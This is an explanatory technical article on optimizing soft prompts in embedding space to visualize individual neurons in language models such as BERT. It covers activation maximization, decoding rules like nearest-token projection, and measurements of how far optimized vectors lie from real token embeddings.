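# Optimizing soft prompts in embedding space to visualize language-model neurons

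## What does it mean to visualize a neuron with a soft prompt?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, computing many thousands of intermediate numbers to do so. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers track, since nobody assigns them a meaning in advance. In one of the field's older methods, researchers choose one of these numbers, called a neuron, and construct an input that makes it as large as possible. They have done this with image models since 2009. With a language model, they adjust the vectors that normally stand for words, a small step at a time, until the neuron's value stops rising. The resulting sequence of vectors is called a soft prompt. To read it, they replace each vector with the nearest real word. But the vectors tend to activate the neuron far more than real words do and to lie far from any real word's vector, so the substituted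 words usually explain little.

### From a sentence to one neuron's activation

BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 30,522 entries, each with a number called a token id. A program called a tokenizer converts the sentence "the crowd left" into three token ids, because each word is common enough to be a single token. BERT adds a marker token at each end, which makes five positions.

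The ids are only labels: token 500 has no more to do with token 501 than with any other. To get something it can compute with, the model uses each id to look up a row in a table, the embedding matrix M, which holds one vector of d numbers for each of the V tokens. In the version of BERT that matters here, V is 30,522 and d is 768. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, write the lookup as a multiplication. Each token becomes a row of V numbers that are all zero except for a single one (a one-hot vector), the rows stack into a matrix X, and the embedded sentence is

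E = XM

For "the crowd left", X has 5 rows and 30,522 columns, and E has 5 rows and 768 columns. Multiplying a one-hot row by M copies one row of M. So when the input is text, the model can receive only the 30,522 token vectors in M, although the space around them is continuous and almost entirely empty. These vectors are a finite set of points, though people sometimes call the region they occupy the "token manifold".

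BERT adds two more vectors to each token's embedding, one for its position in the sequence and one for the segment of the input it belongs to. The sum is the first state of what researchers call the residual stream, a running vector of 768 numbers at each position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in. If h is the stream before a layer, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives the stream after it, leaving out a rescaling step known as layer normalization, as

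h + A(h) + MLP(h + A(h))

Here A is attention, which moves information between positions, so the vector at "left" can reflect that a crowd left. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. BERT applies both in each of its 12 layers.

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations. For example, when the model processes the sentence, the 225th number in layer 7's output at the position of "crowd" is one neuron's activation on that sentence. Studies differ in where they read these numbers. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, read the output of the last dense layer in each BERT layer, before the final layer normalization, which gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 neurons at a given position. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* instead uses the activations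 inside the MLP, before they are projected back down to d dimensions. Poerner and colleagues worked with a model that has no transformer layers. Activation values therefore can't be compared directly across these studies.

### Neurons and features

Many neurons track more than one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a neuron polysemantic if inputs for two distinct concepts both give it a large value and changing that value alters the model's behaviour on both. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, fox faces and the bodies of cars. One common explanation is that models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so they cannot give each concept its own coordinate.

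For this reason much recent work studies features instead. Here, a feature is a direction in activation space that researchers treat as a unit of meaning, and its activation is the extent to which the model's activation vector points along that direction. A neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along a coordinate axis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses a broader definition, in which a feature can be any geometric structure in the space, but raising or suppressing it should change behaviour tied to the concept.

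Features mostly come from sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to approximate a model's activation vector x as the sum b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with a penalty that keeps all but a few of the weights f at zero. The directions d outnumber the dimensions of x, and each weight, or latent, ideally corresponds to a single concept.

In *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues (2025) regard latents as more precise targets than neurons for this reason. The search for an input that excites the target works the same way for both. It needs only a number that depends smoothly on the input, so that one can compute in which direction to change the input to increase the number.

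### Activation maximization in image models

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name, activation maximization. They began from the obvious way to characterize a unit, which is to find the images in the dataset that excite it most. That leaves awkward questions: how many images to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each image matters. But nothing forces the search to stay inside the dataset. With the network's weights θ held fixed, the activation h of a unit is a function of the input x alone, and one can look for

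x* = argmax h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The constraint fixes the length of the input vector. Without it, the problem may have no solution. For example, a first-layer unit is linear in the input before any squashing function is applied, so scaling up a suitable image would increase its activation without limit.

The method starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, takes a step in that direction, rescales the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset, and repeats until the activation hardly grows. Erhan and colleagues tried it on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. Because the method can stop at a local maximum, they ran it from nine random starting points per unit. To their surprise, most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. They also fed the pattern made for one unit to the others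 and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. This check is useful because a pattern that activated every unit wouldn't show what any particular unit responds to.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a large classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs. They searched for an image I that maximized S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the score of a class such as a dog breed and the penalty λ‖I‖² replaces the fixed length. They computed gradients as in ordinary training, but used them to update the image instead of the weights. They maximized the raw class score rather than the network's output probability because an image can also raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of all the others.

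Olah and colleagues applied activation maximization to single hidden neurons in the image model GoogLeNet, as Erhan and colleagues had done in smaller networks, and to whole channels and arbitrary directions in activation space. They described the method's main weakness: without extra constraints, the optimization produces images full of noise and fine repeating patterns, which excite the neuron strongly but do not occur in photographs. Their good pictures depended on adding such constraints. Activation maximization is still used for image models, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives essentially the same update rule as in 2009: x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where f is the activation and η the step size.

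### Why text needs another step

Erhan and colleagues noted that all the techniques they studied require an input that people can display and find meaning in. Any 28 × 28 array of numbers can be displayed as an image, and when the optimization has gone wrong, anyone can see the noise. The same procedure on a language model produces a list of vectors with 768 numbers each, and a person looking at it cannot tell a good result from a bad one.

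Moving gradually from word to word doesn't avoid the problem either. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, note that a pixel can change from green to red through all the shades in between, but no series of words leads from "green" to "red". Embedding vectors can change gradually, but the intermediate vectors may not correspond to any token.

To read the optimized vectors, researchers have to decode them into tokens. They usually do this by nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest under some stated measure, such as the angle between the two vectors. Visualizing neurons in image models has no equivalent step. Decoding also changes the input, so the neuron may respond quite differently to the decoded string than to the optimized vectors.

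This is the difference between a hard prompt and a soft prompt. A hard prompt is a sequence of real tokens, so every row of E comes from M. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that enters the model where token embeddings would normally go, and E can be any matrix of the right size.

Soft prompts are best known from prompt tuning, which papers by Lester and colleagues and by Li and Liang popularized in 2021. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025) describes the standard method, which holds the model's weights fixed, inserts a few randomly initialized vectors, and trains only those vectors on pairs of an instruction and a desired completion. The user judges the vectors by how well they make the model perform a task, so it hardly matters whether they resemble words. To visualize a neuron, one instead optimizes the vectors E to maximize a single activation, argmax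 f(E), without training pairs. Poerner and colleagues described this method in 2018 as embedding optimization. For this purpose, readability matters a great deal, because a person is meant to learn something from the prompt.

### Three things one might want from the method

Someone visualizing a neuron with a soft prompt may want to find the largest possible activation, get a readable description of the neuron, or predict what the neuron does on real text. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from confusing these three aims.

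Someone who wants the largest activation doesn't need to decode the soft prompt, because the activation itself is the result. It indicates how much of the neuron's range ordinary words use. Gradient ascent can stop at a local peak, so the value it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. Baeumel and colleagues lean towards this aim. They object to methods that force the input to become real words, because the best input may lie between words or outside the region of words, where those methods can't find it.

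A readable description must instead be a string in which a person can recognize a pattern. Poerner and colleagues compare strings by how strongly they activate the neuron, and state their assumption that higher activation means a better representation. That assumption is doubtful, because a prompt that a person can understand is a better description than one that activates the neuron more strongly but makes no sense to them. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, expect prompts optimized only for activation to be gibberish, so they also reward fluency and let the user choose how much activation to give up for it.

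To predict a neuron's behaviour on real text, one needs to know when it will be active on sentences that people write. The established method is to run a large corpus through the model and collect the max-activating dataset examples, the passages on which the neuron is most active. Those who prefer optimization point out that any corpus has gaps. Poerner and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on both food words and sports words. If the two rarely appear together, the top passages may show only one of them. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, add that when two properties always occur together in the corpus, such as a topic and the language of the text, one cannot tell from the passages which of the two excites the neuron. Thompson and colleagues point out that scanning a corpus takes a fixed amount of compute that thousands of neurons can share, while optimization has to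 be run separately for each neuron, so it takes little compute for a handful of neurons and a lot for a whole model.

Dataset examples, however, can cover weak and middling activations as well as extreme ones, while optimization generally yields one extreme. In work on image models by Olah and colleagues, one optimized picture suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Further pictures, optimized to differ from one another, pointed to fur texture instead. Dataset examples broadly supported this reading, and they included a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The first optimized picture was a hypothesis that had to be tested against real images. An optimized soft prompt needs the same kind of test, but is harder to test because someone must first turn it into words.

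### Attempts from 2018 to 2026

The work on text up to 2023 optimizes continuous inputs. The attempts listed here from 2024 on mostly search over real tokens and are useful mainly for comparison.

- **2018:** Poerner and colleagues optimized embedding vectors, and then weighted mixtures of tokens, in a small model trained on image captions.
- **2020:** Bäuerle and Wexler tried weighted mixtures of tokens on BERT.
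- **2023:** Baeumel and colleagues optimized inputs for single BERT neurons and for groups of them, without forcing the inputs to become words.
- **2024:** Thompson and colleagues searched over tokens for fluent prompts that excite neurons in Pythia-12B, a larger model.
- **2024:** Shabalin and colleagues applied that token search to sparse-autoencoder latents in Google's Gemma 2 2B.
- **2025:** Graham and colleagues built a benchmark for the task and brought in other language models to keep the prompts fluent.
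- **2026:** Cardoso and colleagues, in a paper that carries a 2025 conference notice but appeared in February 2026, combined two kinds of token search to find prompts for Gemma's latents.

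## How is a soft prompt optimized and turned back into text?

Baeumel and colleagues describe their procedure on BERT step by step and use a very short prompt, which makes it a convenient example. Each input has three positions: BERT's start marker, one free vector and BERT's end marker. With the free vectors, one or several, stacked as the rows of a matrix E, the objective is

E* = argmax over E of f(E)

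where f(E) is the neuron's activation when the model runs on E together with the fixed tokens.

### The algorithm

The steps below follow Baeumel and colleagues, with the decoding added at the end.

1. Choose the target, meaning the single number f(E) to increase. This could be the 225th number in layer 7's output at the position of the free vector.
2. Choose how many vectors to optimize and which real tokens to keep fixed around them.
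3. Fill the free positions with starting values, usually random ones.
4. Run the model forward on the whole sequence and record f(E). The run can stop at the target's layer, because later layers have no effect on f.
5. Backpropagate from f to the inputs. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. It yields a gradient g, which has one entry for each number in E and gives the rate at which f changes with that number. The weights stay frozen.
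6. Replace E with E + ηg, where η is the step size. The fixed tokens do not move.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until f stops rising or the run reaches a set number of steps.
8. Decode each optimized vector into a token.
9. Run the model on the decoded tokens and record f again.

In pseudocode:

```
E = random_vectors(T, d)
repeat N times:
    a = f(model(start, E, end))    # weights frozen
    g = gradient(a, E)             # inputs only
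    E = E + eta * g
    E = limit_length(E)            # optional
tokens = [decode(e, M) for e in E]
check = f(model(start, M[tokens], end))
```

Step 9 is easy to skip, but it is the only check on whether the decoded string excites the neuron. Giving the model the token ids is safer than giving it the printed string, because the tokenizer may split the string into different tokens.

Baeumel and colleagues ran 5,000 steps per neuron, having found that the activation reliably levelled off by then. They sampled 77 neurons from each of BERT's 12 layers, 924 in all, which is a tenth of the neurons at one position. This required about 4.6 million forward and backward passes.

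The activation at which a run levels off can depend on where the run starts. Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on one neuron in Pythia-12B, changing only the random start, and the highest activation each run found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Their method swaps real tokens instead of moving vectors, so these figures don't carry over to soft prompts, but they are a good reason to try several starts per neuron. Starts don't have to be random. Jessica Rumbelow, an AI researcher who optimized embeddings to make a model output a chosen word, began from the centres of clusters of token embeddings or from points close to the target word.

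### Which number to maximize

"The neuron's activation" can mean several different numbers, and the choice affects the result. Many neurons compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a nonlinear function, and one can maximize the value before or after that function. Poerner and colleagues maximized the score before the nonlinearity in the output layer of their language model. This choice avoids a problem they met in the hidden layer, where the neurons end in the function tanh, which never exceeds 1. A weighted sum of 3 already gives 0.995, where the slope is about 0.01, so many different inputs reach nearly the same maximum and the gradient is too small to distinguish well between them. Poerner and colleagues therefore grouped hidden neurons whose activations rose and fell together on text from the corpus, and maximized the mean of each group.

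ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which can stall the optimization. If the weighted sum is −2 at the random start, the activation and its slope are both 0, so the gradient gives no direction in which to move. Maximizing the sum before the ReLU avoids this problem.

The problem matters most for sparse autoencoders, whose latents are inactive on most inputs by design. Let x(E) be the residual stream at the chosen layer and position. With the encoder that *LangFIR* (2026) uses in a study of language-specific features, the objective for latent i is

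fᵢ(E) = ReLU(wᵢ · x(E) + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is one row of the encoder's weight matrix and bᵢ is a constant. *LangFIR* also mentions a variant, the Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the K largest latents and sets the rest to zero. There a latent can have a positive sum and still show no activation, because K others have larger ones. In both designs wᵢ · x(E) + bᵢ changes gradually with the input, so it is the more practical quantity to climb. The feature's direction dᵢ comes from a separate decoder matrix, so maximizing dᵢ · x(E) is a different objective and may lead to a different prompt.

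The target f must also specify the position at which the neuron is read. In BERT, every position can use information from every other, and Baeumel and colleagues read the neuron at the position of the vector they were optimizing. In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. If f comes from the last position, as it does for Cardoso and colleagues, every free vector can affect it. If f comes from an earlier position, the vectors after it have a gradient of zero and keep their initial values. Averaging f over all positions favors prompts that activate the neuron at every position, so if the neuron responds to a single word, the optimized prompt will tend to repeat that word.

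Single neurons, groups and arbitrary directions all fit one formula,

f(E) = w · h(E)

where h(E) is the layer's activation vector and w is a fixed list of weights. If w has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the target is one neuron. If w has 1/k at k places, the target is the mean of k neurons, which is the objective Baeumel and colleagues use for groups. A plain mean has a drawback, which is that one very active neuron can make up for many inactive ones.

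Cardoso and colleagues address this drawback in their search for prompts that excite two latents at once by maximizing what they call an L₀.₁ norm. For two non-negative activations a and b, this is (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10. Activations of 8 and 0 have the same sum as 4 and 4, but the formula gives 8 for the first pair and 4,096 for the second, so it strongly favours prompts that excite both latents. They use it in a search over tokens, but it would work equally well for soft prompts.

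Some objectives that look different are nearly the same. *Language Model Features*, a web article on GPT-2 and the Llama models, sets a large constant C as the target for the chosen outputs and minimizes the sum of the absolute differences from C. As long as every output is below C, raising an output by one unit reduces its difference from C by one unit, so the gradient is the same as for maximizing the sum of the outputs. But changing the measure can change the decoded tokens. The article optimized embeddings for four neurons of GPT-2, first by absolute difference from a target output and then by the angle to it. The first version decoded to "for", "im", "G" and "$", and the second to an exclamation mark, a quotation mark, "qu" and "$".

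### Step size and length

Baeumel and colleagues used plain gradient ascent with a step size of 100, which they call unusual. Optimization did not converge with smaller values, and they suspect this is because a single neuron has very little impact on the network. This explanation is doubtful, since the gradient measures the input's effect on the neuron, not the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. A more ordinary explanation is that the right step size depends on the scale of the quantities involved, so a value that works for one model or one way of writing the input may not work for another. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each number separately, reduce this dependence, but they also follow a different path and can end at a different maximum.

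Baeumel and colleagues put no limit on the length of the vectors, which is risky in some models. Llama's layers, for example, add to the residual stream without rescaling it, so the 2,000th number in the stream after a layer includes the 2,000th number of the input vector. If that number is the target, gradient ascent can increase it without limit by increasing one coordinate of the input, which doesn't show which words the model associates with the neuron. Reading the neuron inside the MLP, or before the layer adds its result to the stream, removes this direct path from input to target.

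Another remedy is to rescale each vector to a fixed length after every step, as Erhan and colleagues did with images. Rumbelow holds the vectors to length 1. Her model's token embeddings were not that length, so she rescaled them too. She reports that this gave better results but gives no figures. She also penalizes distance from the nearest token. Unlike a limit on length, this penalty pulls the vectors towards actual words.

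### Free vectors or free token weights

The procedure so far changes E directly. Poerner and colleagues also tried running gradient ascent on X, the matrix of token weights, and computing E = XM from it. The rows of X no longer have to be one-hot, so the weights can take any value, including large and negative ones. Baeumel and colleagues do this too. For BERT, this means optimizing 30,522 numbers per position instead of 768.

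Writing every vector as a combination of token embeddings may look like a way of keeping it close to the tokens. But it constrains nothing as long as M has rank d, which means that the token vectors do not all lie in a subspace with fewer than d dimensions. To reach any vector e, one can use the weights

x = e(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ

because then xM = e(MᵀM)⁻¹MᵀM = e. So if BERT's matrix has rank 768, free weights reach every point of its 768-dimensional embedding space, including points far from any token. They reach each point in infinitely many ways, since 30,522 − 768 = 29,754 independent directions in the space of weights leave e unchanged. Limits on the weights, such as the softmax and Gumbel-softmax mixtures that Poerner and colleagues went on to try, are what make a real difference to where e can go.

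The parameterization does change the step. Let g be the gradient of f with respect to e. Raising the weight of token v by a small amount δ moves e by δ times that token's embedding m_v, and so changes f by about δ(g · m_v). The gradient with respect to all the weights is therefore gMᵀ, a list of the dot products between g and every token embedding. A step of size η adds ηgMᵀ to x. Multiplying by M gives the effect on the embedding:

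free vectors: e ← e + ηg

free weights: e ← e + ηgMᵀM

For example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens in two dimensions, A = (2, 1), B = (4, 1), C = (12, 0) and D = (0, 4), and the gradient is g = (1, 1). With free vectors, e moves equally along both axes. With free weights, the four tokens gain weight in the proportions 3, 5, 12 and 4, and e moves in the direction (170, 24), about seven times as far along the first axis as along the second, mostly because C is so long. In general, MᵀM stretches the step along directions in which token embeddings are large and shrinks it along directions in which they are small.

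The stretched step still increases the objective if it is small enough, because the gain is proportional to the squared length of gMᵀ, which is positive unless g is zero. Both versions therefore stop at the same points, but they take different routes and so may reach different maxima. In the example, the same η moves e about 120 times as far with free weights, so the two versions' step sizes aren't comparable. Random starts also differ, because random weights tend to give a starting vector along the directions in which token embeddings are large.

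Image researchers use a similar change of variables. According to *DORA* (2022), *Feature Visualization* reduces noise in the resulting image by optimizing the image's frequencies instead of its pixels. Frequencies can represent any image that pixels can, so here too the benefit comes from the path the optimization takes, not from a smaller set of possible inputs. The change of variables has so far brought no comparable benefit for text. In tests by Poerner and colleagues, neither free vectors nor free weights led to strings that could compete with passages from the corpus.

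Baeumel and colleagues also chose weights because they wanted the optimization to affect only the word's meaning, not BERT's position and segment vectors. Optimizing X does leave those two vectors unchanged, but the token part of the sum can still become any vector, including one that has the same effect as a change of position. Optimizing E before BERT adds the other two vectors would give the same separation with far fewer numbers.

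### Four ways to choose a token

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, write nearest-token projection as

token(e) = argmin over v of D(m_v, e)

where D is a distance such as Euclidean distance or cosine distance. The rule treats each position separately, so nothing in it makes neighbouring tokens fit together. Baeumel and colleagues use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, because it always lies between −1 and 1 and is therefore easier to interpret. One could also take the token with the largest dot product m_v · e, which is how GPT-2 scores candidates for the next word. *Language Model Features* uses the pseudoinverse, M⁺ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ. Of all the weightings that produce e exactly, eM⁺ is the one with the smallest sum of squares, and the article picks the token with the largest weight.

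These rules can each select a different token. Suppose optimization in the four-token vocabulary ended at e = (4, 2). Bold marks the token each rule selects.

| Token | Embedding | Cosine | Euclidean distance | Dot product | Pseudoinverse weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | **1.00** | 2.24 | 10 | 0.15 |
| B | (4, 1) | 0.98 | **1.00** | 18 | 0.19 |
| C | (12, 0) | 0.89 | 8.25 | **48** | 0.25 |
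| D | (0, 4) | 0.45 | 4.47 | 8 | **0.42** |

A points in exactly the same direction as e, but B is closer to e. C has the largest dot product with e because it is so long. The pseudoinverse selects D, which has the lowest cosine similarity to e. A weight of 0.25 on C supplies three quarters of e's first coordinate, but most of the second coordinate has to come from D.

The first three rules disagree only because the tokens differ in length. The squared Euclidean distance is

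‖e − m_v‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖m_v‖² − 2(e · m_v)

and if every token had the same length, the smallest distance, the largest dot product and the largest cosine would all belong to the same token. The length of e matters too, but only for Euclidean distance. If e were three times as long, at (12, 6), the nearest token would be C instead of B, while the other three rules would select the same tokens as before. A study that lets its vectors grow freely and then decodes by Euclidean distance may therefore get different words from one that fixes their length, even if the vectors point the same way.

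We can reasonably expect a rule to return a token when given that token's own embedding. Euclidean distance always does, and cosine does unless two tokens' embeddings point in exactly the same direction. The dot product and the pseudoinverse can fail. Given A's embedding, (2, 1), they select C and D, respectively.

*Language Model Features* reports that the pseudoinverse typically turns the embedding of real text back into a nearly one-hot vector, but with a large vocabulary this can't be literally true of most tokens. When each token's embedding is converted back, the weights on the correct tokens add up to d across the vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, they therefore average about 0.015. The correct token may still have the largest weight, but small errors could change that once e moves away from the real embeddings.

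When X itself is optimized, Poerner and colleagues take the token with the largest entry in each row of X, without comparing embeddings. If the weights start at zero and the method is plain gradient ascent, this gives the same answer as the pseudoinverse, because every step is a multiple of some gMᵀ and the final x is therefore the smallest weighting that produces e. If the weights start at random values, the steps don't change x in the 29,754 directions that leave BERT's e unchanged. The starting noise in those directions stays in x and can change which entry is largest without affecting the neuron. Baeumel and colleagues avoid this problem by computing XM first and comparing the result with the vocabulary.

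Decoding always returns some token, even for a vector that the optimization never moved. *Language Model Features* optimized five vectors for neuron 2,000 in the first layer of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. When the neuron was read at all five positions, every vector decoded to "called". When it was read at only one position, that position decoded to "called", and each of the others decoded to the same token whichever position was the target. Those tokens were "are", "I", "ger", "Also" and "lass", one for each position. When the target was the first position, the four later vectors could not affect it and had no gradient, so their tokens are almost certainly the decoded starting values and give no information about the neuron.

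Even "called" may be a decoding error. Neurons 0, 1 and 2 decoded to Llama's markers for an unknown word, the start of a text and the end of a text, which are entries 0, 1 and 2 in its vocabulary. Larger Llama models gave the same words for the same neurons, and so did an untrained one. An untrained model has random embeddings, so a rule that compared e with those embeddings should select different tokens, but the article treats the match as a surprising similarity between the models. One would expect this pattern if gradient ascent had increased the input coordinate with the neuron's own number, and the decoder had then used the number of the largest coordinate as a token id.

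## How far from real tokens do the optimized vectors land?

Poerner et al. and Baeumel et al. both measured how close optimized vectors are to real tokens, which the decoded words don't show. In both studies, the average optimized vector points well away from every real token. In BERT, it is about as close to the nearest token as a random direction would be.

### Single neurons in BERT

Baeumel and colleagues used bert-base-uncased, a lower-case version of BERT, without fine-tuning. For each of 924 neurons, they optimized a single free vector, with no penalty or constraint to pull it towards real words. They also tried every token in the vocabulary in the same position to find the one that activated the neuron most.

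| Average over neurons | Optimized vector | Most activating token |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 10.15 | 1.94 |
| Cosine to the nearest token | 0.124 | 1 |
| Length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |

The optimized vectors' mean activation is 33 times that of the best single tokens. This ratio may not describe every neuron well. For the best tokens, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, which suggests that a few neurons respond to their best token much more strongly than the rest do.

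Baeumel and colleagues considered whether the optimized vectors produce higher activations only because they are longer. They are 1.29 times as long as the best tokens' vectors. If activation grew in proportion to length, this would raise the best tokens' activation from 1.28 to about 1.65, far below the 42.5 that the optimized vectors reach. BERT normalizes each input vector before its first layer, which may be why the lengths stayed so similar even though nothing limited the token weights.

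The gap narrows somewhat in higher layers. In a linear fit, the activation that optimization reaches falls by 1.87 per layer, from about 53 in layer 1 to about 32 in layer 12. The best tokens' activation falls by only 0.03 per layer, so even in layer 12 the optimized vectors produce almost 30 times the activation of the best tokens. The optimized vectors' cosine similarity to the nearest token rises by about 0.005 per layer and averages 0.159 in layer 12. The test for this rise has 2,026 degrees of freedom, whereas 924 neurons would give 922, so it seems to use a larger sample than the other results.

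A cosine of 0.124 corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no similarity. For comparison, Baeumel and colleagues report that "sofa" in BERT's embedding space has a cosine of 0.67 with "couch", 0.33 with "pillows" and 0.15 with "unit". So the average optimized vector is less similar to its nearest word than "sofa" is to "unit".

The optimized vectors are also far from real tokens in Euclidean distance. Given the average lengths in the table, an optimized vector with a cosine of 0.124 to its nearest token is about 26 units away from it. Two tokens of average length with a cosine of 0.15, like "sofa" and "unit", would be about 22 units apart. The optimized vector is 21.8 units from the zero vector, which makes it closer to zero than to the token that is supposed to describe it.

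The nearest words look accordingly random. Baeumel and colleagues list the three closest tokens for three neurons in the first and last layers:

| Layer | Neuron | Nearest tokens, with cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | triple (0.15), slightest (0.14), serie (0.13) |
| 1 | 225 | swollen (0.12), triassic (0.12), skate (0.12) |
| 1 | 574 | fuscous (0.12), sicilian (0.12), snails (0.12) |
| 12 | 0 | castile (0.16), browser (0.16), a Tibetan punctuation mark (0.15) |
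| 12 | 225 | contradictory (0.19), cerambycidae (0.17), conflicting (0.16) |
| 12 | 574 | overheard (0.14), rfc (0.13), sioux (0.13) |

Only neuron 225 in layer 12 shows a hint of a theme, with "contradictory" and "conflicting", but the name of a beetle family comes between them. In most rows the three cosines are nearly equal, so a slightly different vector could easily have decoded to another word.

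For only about three of the 924 neurons (0.3%), the token nearest to the optimized vector was also the token that activated the neuron most. Choosing tokens at random would produce 0.03 matches on average, so the optimized vectors may contain a little information about the best token, but too little to make the method useful for finding that token.

### What cosine would a random direction have?

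Poerner and colleagues report a higher average cosine to the nearest real word, 0.24, or about 76 degrees. They measured it in a small recurrent network with 1,024-dimensional embeddings, which they trained on 566,435 image captions. They don't report the spread or a breakdown by neuron. They take this distance from real words as a sign that optimizing for good vectors is a different goal from finding the real words a researcher wants.

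Whether 0.124 and 0.24 are low depends on the cosine a meaningless vector would have. Neither paper gives this baseline, so the figures below are estimates based on vocabulary size and the number of dimensions.

Suppose one picks a direction at random in a space of d dimensions. Its cosine with any one token embedding is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and for large d it closely follows a normal distribution. Finding the nearest of V tokens means taking the largest of V such cosines. If the token embeddings are spread evenly in all directions, one can treat these as independent draws, which gives

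chance-level cosine ≈ (expected maximum of V standard normal draws) / √d

For BERT, V is 30,522, and the largest of that many standard normal draws is about 4.1 on average. Dividing by the square root of 768, or 27.7, gives a chance-level cosine of about 0.15. Vocabulary size affects the chance level much less than dimension does. With 128,000 tokens the average maximum is still only about 4.4, so a model with that vocabulary and 4,096 dimensions has a chance level of 4.4/64, or about 0.07.

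| Model | d | V | Chance-level cosine (estimate) | Average measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 30,522 | 0.15 | 0.124 |
| Caption model of Poerner and colleagues | 1,024 | 5,000 to 50,000 (assumed) | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Llama 7B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 0.06 | none published |
| A model with a larger vocabulary | 4,096 | 128,000 | 0.07 | none published |

On this estimate, the average optimized vector in BERT is slightly farther from its nearest token than a random direction would be. In layer 12, where the average is 0.159, the two are about equal. The caption model's vectors are closer to real tokens, with roughly twice the similarity expected by chance.

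The optimized vector for neuron 225 in layer 12 has a cosine of 0.19 with "contradictory". By the same estimate, only a few random directions in a thousand would come that close to any token, so the match may be more than a coincidence. One would have to test the word on the neuron to find out.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words. They also mention that the vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit some uninterpretable part of the embedding space where activation happens to be high. Either explanation could leave the vectors as far from words as random vectors are, so the cosines can't be used to tell which is right. When the same procedure targeted groups of several hundred neurons, the resulting vectors were closer to words, so optimizing freely does not always produce vectors this far away.

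### Real tokens are not evenly spread

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that token embeddings point evenly in all directions, which is clearly false in BERT. If it were true, only about 0.3% of the vocabulary, or some 85 tokens, would have a cosine above 0.1 with "sofa". Baeumel and colleagues report that about half of all words have a cosine between 0.1 and 0.2 with "sofa", and around 100 exceed 0.3.

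Many other models have the same property. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) compares the cosines between pairs of input embeddings in a range of models and finds that in almost all of them most cosines are positive, sometimes by a wide margin. Cosines near −1 do not seem to occur. Token embeddings therefore tend to lie in a broad cone around a common direction.

Token embeddings also have structure within the cone. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) computed the cosine between every pair of the same 20,000 tokens in several models, and found that mostly the same tokens are similar to each other in models of the same family. In three Llama 3 models with separate input and output embeddings, however, this held only for the output embeddings. The evidence for shared structure is therefore weaker for those models' input embeddings, which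 are the ones that matter for soft prompts.

A simple model shows how much a common direction changes the chance level. In this model, every token embedding has length 1 and is the sum of a shared vector a·c, where c has length 1, and an individual part that is spread evenly at right angles to c. The average cosine between two tokens is then a². The "sofa" example suggests that this average is about 0.15 for BERT, although one word is not enough for a reliable estimate.

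The chance level hardly changes for a direction picked at random from the whole space. The individual parts have length √(1 − 0.15) = 0.92, so the expected cosine to the nearest token falls from 0.15 to about 0.14. Clusters of similar tokens lower it a little further, because 10 near-synonyms give a random direction fewer than 10 independent chances of a close match. If BERT's vocabulary were equivalent to only 3,000 independent tokens, the chance level would be about 0.12 to 0.13, which is almost exactly what Baeumel and colleagues measured.

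A random vector inside the cone would do much better. If it has the same share of the common direction as a typical token, its expected cosine to the nearest token is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.28

which is more than twice the measured 0.124. So the optimized BERT vectors have not just moved into the gaps between words. They appear to have left the region of the space where words are.

The same calculation casts doubt on the better result of Poerner and colleagues. If the words in their model have an average cosine of only 0.13 with each other, a random vector inside the cone would already reach 0.24. Their vectors may therefore have stayed within the cone without being close to any particular word. Measuring the starting vectors in the same way as the optimized ones could settle this, but neither study reports doing so.

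Baeumel and colleagues also plotted the optimized vectors and the vocabulary with principal component analysis, which projects points onto the few directions along which they vary most. The optimized vectors form a separate cloud from the words. Two more clouds contain about 7,000 non-English symbols and unused tokens, so the vocabulary itself is split. The plot fits the conclusion that the vectors have left the cone, but it is weak evidence that optimization moved them to a distinctive region, since random vectors outside the cone would probably form a separate cloud too.

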